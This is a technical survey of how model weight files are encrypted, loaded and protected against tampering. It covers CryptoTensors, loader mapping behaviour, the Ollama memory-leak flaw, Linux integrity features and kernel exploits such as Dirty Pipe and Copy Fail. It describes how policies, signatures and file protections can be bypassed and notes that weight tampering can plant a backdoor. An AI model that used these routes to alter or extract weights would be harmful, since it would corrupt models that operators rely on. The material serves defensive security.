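CryptoTensors adds four fields to the text labels in the safetensors header. Loaders that support CryptoTensors act on these fields, while ordinary loaders ignore them.

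- *crypto_keys* identifies the keys and gives places to look for them, such as a local file, a web address or a key service. It does not contain the secret keys.
- *encryption* holds what the loader needs to decrypt each encrypted tensor, including an encrypted copy of that tensor's own key.
- *policy* contains two sets of rules written in Rego, a language for access policies. The loader evaluates the local policy, and the key service evaluates the remote one.
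- *signature* is a digital signature over the rest of the header.

The writer of the file generates a random key for each tensor it encrypts. In the paper's tests, it encrypts with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces a tag, a short value that depends on both the data and the key. If somebody without the key changes the encrypted tensor, the tag will almost certainly not match, and decryption will fail.

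The writer then encrypts, or "wraps", all the tensor keys with a single master key. To change the master key for a new customer, the owner only has to wrap the tensor keys again, and the library has a function for this. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that means re-encrypting less than 13 KB of keys (399 tensors at 32 bytes each) rather than 16 GB of weights. But the tensor keys stay the same, so a former customer who saved them can also decrypt the new customer's file.

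Under this arrangement, a loader can decrypt one tensor without decrypting the others, but anyone with the master key can decrypt every encrypted tensor in the file. Zhu and colleagues' description of the arrangement as "fine-grained access control" is therefore only partly true. To give two customers access to different tensors, the owner would need separate files with separate master keys.

An encrypted tensor takes up the same number of bytes as the original because the tags and other extra data go in the header. Every tensor therefore keeps its position, and an ordinary safetensors loader can open the file without an error. It will load meaningless numbers as weights, so the model won't work, but the original weights stay secret.

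The header stays in plain text so that model hubs and loaders can read it. Anyone with the file can see the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture. (The library's documentation claims in one place that the header is encrypted, but its own description of the format shows otherwise.)

### Loading one encrypted model

In the paper's design, loading an encrypted copy of Qwen3-8B from a remote key service would go as follows:

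1. The loader reads the header and looks for *crypto_keys*. If the field is missing, it treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It obtains the public key for checking the signature, using the information in the header. It then removes the signature from its copy of the header and checks that the signature matches what remains.
3. It evaluates the local policy, which may require it to collect facts about the machine, such as a device identifier.
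4. It sends the header and those facts to the key service. The service checks the signature again, evaluates the remote policy and returns the master key if the request passes.
5. When the program asks for a tensor, the loader unwraps that tensor's key, decrypts the weights and checks the tag. It keeps the decrypted weights in memory so that it doesn't have to repeat the work.

The public CryptoTensors library changes the order. According to its source code, it gets the master key before it checks the signature or the local policy. If the local policy then refuses the load, the program already has the key in memory.

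### Why encrypted files load slowly

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, repeating each measurement 20 times. Encryption added about 0.25 KB to the header for each tensor. For the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 707 tensors, it added 178 KB to a file of about 65 GB.

Loading took much longer. The table gives times for the largest model, first for reading every tensor with two common Python libraries and then for loading the model in two programs that run language models.

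| Software | Ordinary safetensors | Fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95.3 seconds |
| NumPy | 41.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 21.2 seconds | 107.7 seconds |
| vLLM | 7.6 seconds | 111.9 seconds |

Most of this time went on copying and converting data. In a PyTorch test, one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that time, turning the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took 13.5%. At the same speed, decrypting the whole 65 GB would take about 12 of the 95 seconds.

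The difference between PyTorch and NumPy has the same cause. PyTorch can memory-map an ordinary safetensors file without copying it, while NumPy's loader makes a copy even when the file is unencrypted. Encryption therefore made loading about 60 times slower in PyTorch but only slightly more than twice as slow in NumPy.

The PyTorch figure also exaggerates the slowdown on a first load. The models were on a hard disk, which could not have supplied 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so most of the file must already have been in the page cache. At 250 MB per second, a typical speed for such a disk, the first read would take more than four minutes with or without encryption.

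The extra copies also tripled peak memory use in PyTorch, from about 65 GB to 195 GB. Better code can reduce this peak. The public library already reads each tensor into a single buffer, decrypts it there and lets recent versions of Python use that buffer directly. But programs that load an encrypted file can't share one usable copy through the page cache, because the cache holds only the encrypted version. Each program needs its own decrypted copy, which cancels the saving from memory mapping.

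Once the model was loaded, encryption had little effect on how fast it generated text. Speed stayed within 6% of the original in Transformers and 3% in vLLM, because both were then computing with decrypted weights.

### Which of the rules can a user ignore?

A user who controls the machine can bypass the local policy by replacing the loader, which is ordinary software, with a version that skips the check. If the master key is also on the machine, in a file or an environment variable (the library supports both), the modified loader can decrypt everything.

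Even an unmodified loader can't check much at present. In version 0.2.3, the CryptoTensors policy code gives the local policy no information about the user or the machine, though that input is marked in a comment as reserved for future use. A rule that allows loading only on certain servers therefore can't check which server it is running on. If the owner doesn't write a policy, the default allows every load.

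The remote policy is harder to bypass because the key service evaluates it on a machine that the user doesn't control. Even a modified loader cannot decrypt the weights without the key. The signature on the header matters here too, because without it a user could replace a strict remote policy with a permissive one before sending the header to the service.

In the paper's design, the service still has to decide whom to trust, and it bases that decision on what the loader reports. A modified loader could report false information. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence about the software a machine is running, can make this much harder.

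Releasing the key also gives up most of the owner's control. The user can save the master key or the decrypted weights and keep using them after a licence expires. The library stores decrypted tensors in ordinary memory, where the machine's administrator and any code in the same program can read or change them. The loader checks the tags only when it decrypts, so it doesn't detect later changes. The *policy* field has no built-in way to mark a tensor as read-only after loading.

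Owners who publish encrypted files need the master key to stay secret for as long as the model is valuable. KoalaVault's *Koava*, a commercial tool, converts models to CryptoTensors and can upload them to Hugging Face. If the upload is public, anyone can download the encrypted model and keep it. If the master key leaks years later, changing it on the server would not protect those copies.

### Changes that the signature misses

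The signature covers the header but not the weights, so it protects an encrypted tensor only indirectly, through the tensor's tag in the signed header. The tag exposes changes by anyone who lacks the key but offers much less protection against people who have it. With AES-GCM, a key holder can alter a tensor so that it still matches the original tag, which would be infeasible with a SHA-256 digest. A customer who can write to another customer's copy could therefore tamper with it undetected if both copies use the same tensor keys.

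Unencrypted tensors have no such protection. CryptoTensors lets the owner leave some tensors unencrypted, and the paper describes tags only for the encrypted ones. The library's code adds no digest for unencrypted tensors and returns their contents without checking them. An attacker who can write to the file can change these weights, and the signature will remain valid because the header hasn't changed.

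Zhu and colleagues recommend partial encryption to save time. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in Qwen3-8B made saving the file only about 5% slower, and they suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. Partial encryption may keep the valuable weights secret, but in this test it would leave about 359 of the 399 tensors open to undetected changes. An attacker may need to change only one of them, since the smallest backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted in a language model changed 6,144 weights.

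The format could close this gap by adding a SHA-256 digest of every tensor to the signed header. The digests for the 359 unencrypted tensors would take up about 11.5 KB, or somewhat more as text. For large tensors, the header could store the root of a Merkle tree instead of a single digest, so that the loader could still fetch and check one part at a time.

An attacker could also avoid the signature check by replacing the protected file with an ordinary safetensors file. That file has no encryption fields, so the library's loader accepts it without checking a signature, even if the calling program has supplied keys. Accepting both kinds of file makes CryptoTensors easy to adopt, but an operator who expects a protected model needs a separate check that rejects unprotected files.

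If the loader accepts a public key from whatever address the header gives, an attacker can write a new header, sign it and point the loader to the matching key. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which keys or certificate authorities to trust. The format can include certificates for checking keys, but the list of trusted authorities has to come from outside the file.

### Encrypted loading in Tensorizer and OpenVINO

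Tensorizer, a model format and loader from the cloud company CoreWeave, is designed for speed. It encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB, each with its own tag, and decrypts them in place, which avoids the copying that slowed CryptoTensors in the paper's tests. Tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* reports speeds of up to 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, enough to decrypt the 65 GB model in about two seconds. This is the developers' own figure and excludes the time to read the file from disk.

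Tensorizer users must store the key themselves and decide who gets it. Tensorizer also doesn't authenticate the header, which includes tensor names and shapes. CoreWeave warns that the encryption doesn't protect against someone reordering chunks or cutting some off, because each remaining chunk would still pass its own check.

The public CryptoTensors library now uses 2 MiB chunks too, but it ties each chunk's encryption to its position and stores all the tags in the signed header. A chunk in the wrong place therefore fails to decrypt. Tensorizer is stricter about unencrypted files, which it rejects if the user has asked for decryption.

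OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, has traditionally left encryption to the application. Its 2024 security guide tells developers to decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory and pass it to the runtime. The application can encrypt the description of the model's structure as well as the weights, which hides the architecture that a CryptoTensors header reveals. The application must also provide its own protection against tampering. An example on the OpenVINO blog uses AES in CBC mode, which hides the data but produces no tag to detect tampering, and the post warns that this protects the model only on disk.

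Intel has also offered a separate Security Add-on, which lets developers define access rules for a model and lets distributors check customers' licences. *Newest release of OpenVINO 2025.4 is here* (2025), a repost of Intel's announcement, listed support for encrypted model files in OpenVINO GenAI, Intel's toolkit for generative models, so its users may no longer have to write the decryption step themselves.

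With any of these methods, the runtime may later write an unprotected version of the model back to disk. Nvidia's *Cybersecurity Disclosures* describe this risk for TensorRT-RTX, a relative of TensorRT for consumer GPUs. TensorRT-RTX saves a compiled engine file even if the original model was encrypted, and someone who obtains that file may be able to reconstruct the model.

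## Do different loaders treat the same file as read-only?

Whether a program can change the weights it has loaded depends on the loader and its settings, which the model's publisher usually doesn't control. Of the six loaders in the table, only llama.cpp gives the program read-only memory by default. NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, can do so on request, but PyTorch has no such option.

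The table covers weights in main memory, before any transfer to a GPU.

| Loader and setting | How it gets the weights | Can the program change them? | Does the change reach the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, default | Copy | Yes | No |
| PyTorch, mapping on | Private mapping | Yes | No |
| PyTorch, mapping on and set to shared | Shared mapping | Yes | Yes |
| Safetensors in PyTorch, default | Private mapping | Yes | No |
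| Safetensors in PyTorch, "pread" setting | Copy | Yes | No |
| NumPy, ordinary load | Copy | Yes | No |
| NumPy, mapping mode "r" | Read-only mapping | No | No |
| NumPy, mapping mode "c" | Private mapping | Yes | No |
| NumPy, mapping mode "r+" | Shared mapping | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp, default | Read-only shared mapping | No | No |
| llama.cpp, mapping off | Copy | Yes | No |
| MLX, safetensors file | Copy, made when the program first needs the tensor | Yes | No |
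| ONNX Runtime, weights in a separate file | Private mapping on Linux and macOS | Yes, though not through its normal interface | No |

### PyTorch's two kinds of mapping

By default, PyTorch copies each block of weights from disk to main memory and then moves it to the device named in the checkpoint, which may be a GPU. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation describes an optional setting that maps the file into memory instead, so that the program loads weights only when it uses them. The setting doesn't work with checkpoints in PyTorch's oldest file format.

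A separate setting determines the type of mapping. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, in a copy from shortly before version 2.6, accepts only private and shared mappings. Private was still the default in PyTorch 2.9.1. Both types are writable, so PyTorch's loader has no option to make the processor block writes.

Choosing "shared" saves very little memory when several programs load the same model, because private mappings already let programs use the same physical pages until one of them makes a change. Unlike a private mapping, a shared one lets a program alter the file. The setting can also apply to the whole program, so a load that asks only for mapping may get a shared one because of code in another library.

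In shared mode, PyTorch maps the entire checkpoint and gives the program write access to all of it, including *data.pkl*, which holds the instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. A stray write could damage those instructions, and even an intended change to a weight leaves the checksum stored in the file out of date. An operator can prevent both problems by removing the program's write permission on the file, which makes a shared load fail.

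When sharing is on, PyTorch's lower-level mapping function, *torch.from_file*, creates the requested file if it doesn't exist. A misspelt file name can therefore produce a new file with no model in it, whereas a private mapping would produce an error.

Some users misunderstand these settings. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Torch.load, should I just always use mmap?*, one person replied that with a mapped file, "Obviously, you cannot overwrite its values." The original poster then wondered whether this would prevent training on the CPU. It wouldn't with the default private mapping, because the kernel copies each page when training first changes it. Many programs also copy the loaded tensors into a model they have already built, and after that the model no longer depends on the mapping.

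### The other loaders

Safetensors uses PyTorch's own mapping function with sharing off, so its tensors behave like those from a private PyTorch mapping. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists mapping as the default and "pread", which reads the bytes into memory, as the alternative. With either method, a program can change the weights in memory, but the changes don't reach the file.

NumPy offers the clearest choice. Its ordinary load function copies the data, and its mapping function takes a mode that sets what the program may do. The mapping function can map any file if the program supplies an array's position, shape and number type, so it can also map tensors inside a safetensors file. But its default mode is "r+", so a programmer who doesn't specify a mode gets a writable shared mapping, the most dangerous of the three.

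In llama.cpp, the processor blocks stray writes to the mapped weights. Older versions turned mapping off when a user merged extra trained weights into the model, because the merge had to overwrite the originals. This removed both the protection and the memory savings.

ONNX Runtime treats stored weights as constants, but on Linux and macOS it maps them into memory as private and writable. Its rule against changing constants therefore applies to callers who use its interface, but a bug or hostile code elsewhere in the program can still overwrite the weights. ONNX Runtime may also rearrange some weights into a faster layout, which creates another copy.

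MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, reads the weights into memory it allocates, so a program can change them there without affecting the file.

### Differences between operating systems

Linux, Windows and macOS all support read-only, private and shared mappings, but PyTorch always uses a private mapping on Windows and doesn't let scripts change it. A script that selects a shared mapping to save its changes on Linux would stop with an error at that step on Windows.

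Apple's recent computers use 16 KB pages, so the first write to a page in a private mapping copies four times as much data as on a system with 4 KB pages. The CPU and GPU also share memory, so llama.cpp can let the GPU read the mapped pages directly. A later change to the file can then change the weights the GPU is using.

The safetensors developers recommend "pread" over mapping when PyTorch uses the GPU on Apple machines, because the loader can then read the file straight into memory that the GPU can use.

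### Adding 1 to the first weight

Suppose the first weight in a model file is 0.5. A program loads the file and tries to add 1 to that weight while a second process has the same file mapped read-only and shared, as llama.cpp does. The result depends on how the first program holds the weight.

| How the first program holds the weight | First program | Second process | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mapping | 0.5, after an error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
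| Writable private mapping | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writable shared mapping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Copy on a separate GPU | 1.5 on the GPU; 0.5 in any copy left in main memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the read-only mapping, NumPy checks its own record of whether an array is writable and responds to a write attempt with an ordinary Python error, which the program can handle. Code that bypasses NumPy and writes to the memory address causes a segmentation fault.

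With the shared mapping, the changes accumulate. If the first program adds 1 every time it starts, the file will contain 2.5 after the second run and 3.5 after the third. With any of the other methods, each run starts from 0.5 again.

The private mapping saves no memory if the program changes one weight on every page, because the kernel then copies the whole model. The 16 GB example file has 8 billion weights, and with 4 KB pages, changing about 3.9 million of them, one per page, would be enough.

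With the GPU copy, even a check of main memory may find 0.5 while the model computes with 1.5.

### Why PyTorch has no read-only tensors

NumPy gives each array a WRITEABLE flag and blocks changes to the array when the flag is false. According to the documentation for an old NumPy release, users can change this flag themselves, with limits on turning it back on. If the array owns its memory, any code in the program can make it writable again, so the flag prevents accidental changes but not deliberate ones. For a read-only mapping, NumPy does not allow the flag to be turned on, and the processor would block the write anyway.

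JAX, Google's library for numerical computing and machine learning, makes all its arrays immutable. To change one value, a program uses JAX to create a new array with that change, leaving the original as it was. This can use more memory, although JAX can often reuse the original array's memory when it is no longer needed.

PyTorch tensors have no read-only flag or other rule against changing them. This causes trouble when a program turns a read-only NumPy array into a tensor without copying it. According to PyTorch's *torch.from_numpy* documentation, the array and the tensor share memory, so a change to either appears in the other. PyTorch warns the program that the array is read-only but still returns a writable tensor.

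An older version of the warning, which a user posted in the forum thread *Avoid writeable warning when copying numpy into pytorch tensor*, told users that they could write to the "supposedly non-writeable" array through the tensor. The version in PyTorch 2.6's *tensor_numpy.cpp* instead warns of "undefined behavior", which means that PyTorch doesn't guarantee what will happen.

The newer wording is more accurate, because the result depends on why the array was read-only:

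- If only NumPy's flag protected the array, the write succeeds and the "read-only" array changes without an error.
- If the array comes from a read-only file mapping, the processor blocks the write and the program usually crashes.

Neither result affects the file. The warning appears only once per program, so a user whose program converts 300 read-only arrays sees one message and may reasonably assume it refers to one array.

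A similar warning often puzzles people whose files are writable. When a Python program reads a file in the usual way, it gets the contents as a *bytes* object, which programs are not supposed to change. PyTorch can build a tensor on top of that object, and then warns that the memory isn't writable. The warning is unrelated to the file's permissions on disk. Copying the data into writable memory removes the problem.

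### What disappears when libraries share a tensor

PyTorch 2.6 marks every NumPy array it creates from a tensor as writable, even if the tensor came from a read-only array. A program can therefore convert a read-only NumPy array to PyTorch and back without copying, and end up with a writable array over the same memory. NumPy will then allow writes that it would have blocked on the original array. If the memory belongs to a read-only mapping, the writable flag is wrong, and writing will crash the program.

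PyTorch is stricter with GPU arrays shared through the CUDA array interface, which Python libraries use to exchange an array's location and whether it is read-only. PyTorch 2.6 rejects arrays marked read-only and raises an error. This is less convenient than a warning but safer, since the program can't go on to change data that another library has marked read-only.

Many libraries now exchange tensors through DLPack, a common format for describing a tensor in memory. DLPack 1.0 added a flag that marks a tensor as read-only. Older software always reports this flag as false, according to the documentation of pyo3-dlpack, a Rust library for DLPack. A false value can therefore mean either that the tensor is writable or that the sending software could not mark it as read-only.

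The receiving library also has to enforce the flag. PyTorch's *torch.utils.dlpack* (2018) warns that importing a tensor shares its memory, and that changes may cause unexpected problems if the other library uses read-only flags or immutable data. It leaves the user to decide whether sharing is safe. For example, if PyTorch changes memory shared with a JAX array, JAX may then compute with the changed value, even though JAX arrays are supposed to be immutable.

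PyTorch's current documentation also describes a wrapper for exporting tensors to other libraries. The wrapper sets DLPack's read-only flag without copying the data, but it doesn't stop code that ignores the flag from changing the weights. Any PyTorch operation on the wrapper other than export raises an error, so a program that needs to compute with the weights must keep using the original tensor, which remains writable.

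Copying is the reliable way to keep the two libraries from affecting each other. DLPack's *python_spec.rst* describes an option, added to the relevant Python standard in 2023, that lets the receiver request or forbid a copy. If the sender makes a copy, it must set another flag to indicate this, which confirms that the receiver is the only user of that memory. Copying the example model takes another 16 GB.

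### A mapping is not a snapshot

A program that has finished copying a weight file into memory keeps those weights if someone later changes the file, but a program that has memory-mapped the file may not.

If someone overwrites a memory-mapped model file in place with a fine-tuned version that has the same layout, a running program with a shared mapping reads the new data as it is written. On Linux, a program with a private mapping normally does too, except on pages it has already changed, but this isn't guaranteed. For a while, the program may compute some layers with old weights and others with new ones. This would cause no error, because the two versions have the same layout.

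If the new file has a different layout, the program will look for tensors in the wrong places, because it reads the header only when it loads the model. It will most likely produce nonsense, though perhaps not immediately, because the changed parts of the file may belong to layers it hasn't reached yet.

Shortening the file has a more abrupt effect, since on Linux and macOS the resulting error signal usually kills the program. This can happen without an attacker, because many programs save a file by emptying it first and then writing the new contents. If a fine-tuning script maps a model and later saves to the same path, it may empty the file that still holds the tensors it is about to write, which crashes the script and destroys the model. Windows normally doesn't allow a mapped file to be shortened, so the save fails but the original survives.

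A safer way to replace a model is to write the new version under a temporary name and then rename it over the old one. On Linux and macOS, programs that have already mapped the old file keep using its contents and programs that start later get the new file, so each program has a complete version of the model. On Windows, the rename may fail until every program has closed the old file.

Delayed loading creates the same risk before the model first runs. When PyTorch maps a checkpoint, the load function can finish before it has read most of the weights from disk. MLX also reads each tensor only when the program needs it. Someone with write access can therefore change the file after an operator checks its digest but before the program first uses the weights. Copying the weights into memory and then checking that copy prevents this, but it slows startup and uses more memory.

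### When the header is false

All these protections assume that the loader reads only the model's own data. In 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that broke this assumption in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer or server. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains how a GGUF file with a false header could make Ollama reveal parts of its own memory.

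When Ollama converted an uploaded model to a different number type, it used the shape in the header to calculate how many numbers to read, without checking that the file contained that many. If it contained fewer, Ollama read past the end of the tensor into adjacent memory and stored the result in the new model file as if it were weights.

The neighbouring memory could contain other users' prompts, the operator's instructions and secret keys for other services. An outsider who could reach the server could retrieve the new file without a password. Read-only pages would not have prevented this, because the program was allowed to read all the memory involved. Ollama identified uploaded files by their SHA-256 digests, but this didn't help either, because a file with a false header still has a valid digest.

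According to Cyera, the corrected version checks each tensor's declared number of elements against the available data before it converts anything. *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions before 0.17.1 as vulnerable. The safetensors library's layout checks would have rejected a header whose declared size didn't match the data.

Ollama's loader may lack a check that the original GGUF loader has. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) reports that the original loader, written in C++, compares every read with the number of bytes left in the file and would reject the same model. Ollama wrote its own loader in Go, which normally prevents reads outside the intended memory, but the conversion code used a feature that switches this protection off. An AI agent wrote Suiche's post, and its account of where the leaked memory came from differs from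 Cyera's and NVD's, so the comparison between the two loaders is worth confirming in the source code.

It is unclear how many servers were at risk. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, but not all of them necessarily ran a vulnerable version. The sources also disagree on whether Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. Cyera's advisory says it does, while NVD's entry says it accepts them only from the same machine by default and that many operators choose the more open setting.

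Operators had little warning that they needed to update. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The next day, the researcher warned that users might not install the new version quickly if the release notes didn't identify it as a security fix. The public vulnerability record did not appear until 1 May.

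## How does an operating system keep a weight file unchanged, and when has it failed?

An operating system can block changes to a weight file no matter which loader a program uses. Most model servers run Linux, and the table lists six of its protections against such changes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Writes from accounts without write permission | The file's owner and the administrator |
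| Immutable attribute | Writing, deleting and renaming by every account | The administrator, by clearing the attribute |
| Read-only mount | Writes made through that mount | The administrator, or anyone who can reach the file by a writable route |
| Mandatory access control | Writes that a central policy doesn't allow | Whoever can change the policy |
| fs-verity | Any change to one file's contents | Anyone who can put a different file in its place, unless someone checks the digest |
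| dm-verity | Any change to a whole volume | Whoever chooses the root digest when the volume starts |

All six depend on the kernel applying its own rules correctly. Several kernel flaws, including a group that researchers disclosed in April and May 2026, let ordinary users change the page cache's copy of files they were only allowed to read.

### Permissions, the immutable attribute and read-only mounts

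File permissions protect a file well from other users, but its owner can change them at any time. If the program that serves a model runs under the account that owns the weights, hostile code in that program can give itself write permission and alter the file. Operators can prevent this by having a different account own the file and giving the serving program read-only access.

Permissions leave two other gaps. Linux checks them when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open for writing can keep writing to it after the owner removes write permission. Linux also treats replacing a file as a change to its folder, not to the file, so someone who can write to the folder can usually delete a read-only model and put another there under the same name.

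The immutable attribute closes the second gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it makes a file's contents read-only and prevents anyone from deleting or renaming the file, linking to it, or changing its owner or permissions. A serving program without administrator rights can't clear the attribute, but an intruder who gains those rights can.

A mount makes a file system, or part of one, appear at a chosen folder. If the mount is read-only, the kernel rejects writes through it, even if the file's own permissions allow them. But the restriction applies only to that mount. If the machine also has a writable mount of the same storage, a program can change the weights there, and programs that use the read-only mount will see the new values.

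A container runs a program with its own set of files but shares the machine's kernel with other containers. Its files usually come from a stack of read-only layers, with one writable layer on top. When a program opens a file from a lower layer for writing, the kernel first copies the whole file into the writable layer. Changing one weight in the 16 GB example file would take another 16 GB of disk space. That container would then use the altered copy, while other containers would still use the original.

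An operator who wants such writes to fail can keep the weights out of the container's own layers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can mount a separate image as a read-only volume. The container can then read the model but can't make a modified copy at the same path. The host machine's administrator can still access the underlying files.

### Rules that the file's owner can't override

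Under ordinary permissions, a file's owner decides who can read or change it. Mandatory access control, which SELinux and AppArmor provide on Linux, adds a central policy that the owner cannot override. An administrator could use this policy to let the serving program read the model folder but allow only a deployment tool to write to it. The kernel would then block the serving program's writes even if its account owned the files.

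A mandatory access control policy can restrict even programs that run with administrator rights. If hostile code gained those rights inside the serving program, it still couldn't alter the weights, as long as the policy continued to apply to that program and didn't let it load a new policy. Mandatory access control is therefore stronger than the immutable attribute when it is configured well, but it may add nothing if the policy leaves the serving program unrestricted.

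None of these protections checks the data, so none would reveal that someone had removed the drive and edited the weights on another computer.

### How fs-verity protects a single file

When an operator turns on fs-verity for a file, the kernel builds a Merkle tree over the contents and stores it with the file. From then on, the kernel refuses to open the file for writing, even for an administrator. On ext4 and f2fs, two common Linux file systems, nobody can turn the protection off. Someone could bypass the file system and write directly to the drive, but the altered data would no longer match the tree.

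The kernel won't turn on fs-verity while any program has the file open for writing. This closes the first gap that permissions leave, because no program that opened the file earlier can still write to it. Building the tree requires reading the whole file, which can take a while for a large model. If something interrupts the build, the file stays as it was.

A weight file that has been copied or restored from a backup has no fs-verity protection until someone turns it on for that file. The kernel also can't accept a ready-made Merkle tree from the model's publisher, so each server has to build its own.

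The documentation lists support in ext4, f2fs and btrfs, all of which are local file systems. A January 2026 entry in the *History log of /linux/fs/verity/pagecache.c* mentions upcoming support for a fourth, XFS. Operators who keep models on network storage may therefore have to copy them to a local drive first.

### The tree for a 16 GiB file

The arithmetic is simplest for a 16 GiB file (about 17.2 billion bytes), which is slightly larger than the 16 GB example. The 16 GiB file divides into 4,194,304 blocks of 4 KiB. Each file block has a 32-byte SHA-256 digest, and a 4 KiB block of the tree can hold 128 digests.

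| Level | Digests | Blocks needed to hold them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,194,304 | 32,768 | 128 MiB |
| 2 | 32,768 | 256 | 1 MiB |
| 3 | 256 | 2 | 8 KiB |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 KiB |

The tree has 33,027 blocks and takes up about 129 MiB, or 0.79% of the file. Its root hash is the digest of the single block at level 4.

The root alone doesn't identify the file, because two different files can have the same root. A 4 KiB file whose contents were exactly the level 4 block would need no further tree levels, so its root would be the digest of that block, which is also the root for the 16 GiB model. To tell them apart, fs-verity computes a final digest over the root, the file's size, the block size and the hashing method. Operators compare or sign this final digest.

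### What the kernel checks when a page arrives

When a program needs a page that isn't in memory, the kernel reads it from the drive, computes its digest and compares that with the digest in the level 1 block. To verify the level 1 block, it checks that block against level 2 and continues upwards until it reaches the root or a block it has already checked.

Checking one page of the 16 GiB file can take five digests, but a program that reads the file from start to finish rarely needs all five. After the first page in each group of 128, the level 1 block is in memory, so the other 127 pages need only one digest each. Reading pages in random order is slower.

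If a digest doesn't match, the program never receives the data. An ordinary read returns an error, and access through a memory mapping causes an error signal that usually ends the program. A failing drive would therefore stop the model instead of silently changing a weight.

fs-verity also deals with the delay between checking a mapped file and using it. The kernel checks each page when it arrives, and it does so again if it discards the page and later needs it back. The operator gets this without making a private copy of the model.

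### Why somebody has to approve the digest

fs-verity proves only that a file matches its own tree. An intruder can delete the real model, put an altered one in its place and turn on fs-verity for the replacement. The kernel will then protect the altered weights just as strictly as it protected the originals.

Some trusted software therefore has to compare the file's digest with a value that the intruder couldn't change. This takes almost no time, because the kernel stores the digest and can return it without reading 16 GiB again. The software should open the file, check the digest of that open file, and then load the weights from it. If it checks the file by name and opens it afterwards, someone could swap the file in between. The software also has to reject any file that doesn't use fs-verity, or an intruder could supply an ordinary one.

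The approved value can come from a list on protected storage or from a signature. The kernel can do the comparison itself through its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which applies a system-wide policy and can refuse files without a valid signature. fs-verity also has a signature check, but the kernel's developers urge great care in using it. The check doesn't require a file to use fs-verity, and it accepts the same set of keys for every file on the machine.

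Even with an approved digest, fs-verity covers only a file's contents. *Using Composefs in OSTree* points out that someone can still change a file's permissions, or add, remove or replace files in the same folder. If a model comes as several files, an operator might protect the weights but leave the chat template open to poisoning.

Composefs stores a description of a whole model folder in one file that fs-verity protects. The description lists each file's name, permissions and expected digest, so one approved digest for the description covers the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template. Files with identical contents need only one copy on disk, so two models that share a tokenizer don't store it twice.

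### Protecting a whole volume with dm-verity

dm-verity applies the same kind of tree to an entire storage volume, including folders, file names and permissions. An operator can build a read-only volume that contains everything a model needs and start it with an approved root digest. Adding a file or changing a permission would alter the underlying data, and the kernel would reject that data when it next read it from the drive.

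The kernel's developers recommend dm-verity for read-only file systems, and fs-verity for files that must be on a writable one because people update them separately. Each new version of a model on a dm-verity volume requires a new volume with a new digest. A related tool, dm-integrity, allows writes but is slower. It checks each sector separately, so it has no root digest to identify the whole model.

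Here too, the root digest must come from a safe source. If an administrator can start another volume with a different digest and mount it at the same path, programs will load whatever that volume contains. Fixing the digest in the signed software that starts the machine can make this harder.

The checking code can also have flaws. Debian's *CVE-2022-20572* describes a missing permission check in dm-verity that could let code modify read-only files on Android. An attacker needed system privileges first, so the flaw mattered mainly because it could bypass a protection meant to restrict even privileged code.

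### Sealing weights that are already in memory

File protections don't cover weights that a program has copied into its own memory. Linux offers two kinds of seal for data there.

The first kind applies to a memfd, a file that exists only in memory. A service can copy a model into a memfd, check the copy's digest and then seal the file against writing, growing and shrinking. Nobody can remove these seals, including the program that added them. Ten programs can then map the same 16 GB, and none can change the weights for the others or shorten the file while they are using it. The drawback is that when memory runs short, the kernel can't simply discard the sealed file's pages, as it can with cached pages from a disk.

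The second kind, mseal, arrived in Linux 6.10 in 2024. It fixes the permissions of pages in part of one program's memory until the program ends. It doesn't make the pages read-only, so a loader would have to do that before sealing them. Without the seal, hostile code inside the program could use a system call to make the pages writable again.

Such code could still write to read-only pages through Linux's debugging interfaces, unless an administrator has restricted them. It could also leave the sealed weights alone and make the program compute with a different copy. Neither seal protects weights in a separate GPU's memory.

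### Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe

The page cache is a weak point in these protections because the kernel must be able to write to it. If a flaw makes the kernel write to a cached page on a user's behalf, the processor doesn't block the write, and the kernel may never check whether the user has permission to make it.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), a flaw made public in 2016, let users change files that they were allowed only to read. It affected the mechanism that gives a program its own copy of a page when it writes to a private mapping. Tom's Hardware describes the effect as turning a read-only mapping into a writable one.

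Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) had a similar effect and was easier to exploit. Kellermann (2022) reported in *CVE-2022-0847* that anyone with an account on the machine could overwrite data in files opened as read-only, in immutable files and in files on read-only mounts. The flaw therefore defeated the first three protections in the table. ZDNet's *'Dirty Pipe' Linux vulnerability discovered* quotes him explaining that the kernel can always write to the page cache, and that the faulty code never checked permissions. The flaw worked even on files from a CD-ROM, which nobody can write to.

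*The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* recounts how Kellermann found the flaw after a customer complained about log files that wouldn't decompress. A kernel bug had damaged the files, and the same kind of bug could damage a model without any attacker.

### Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that performs encryption for other programs. It lets an ordinary user write four bytes of their choice at any position in the cached copy of any file they can read. By repeating the write, an attacker can change as much of that copy as they like. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reports that the attack works without the lucky timing that Dirty COW needed.

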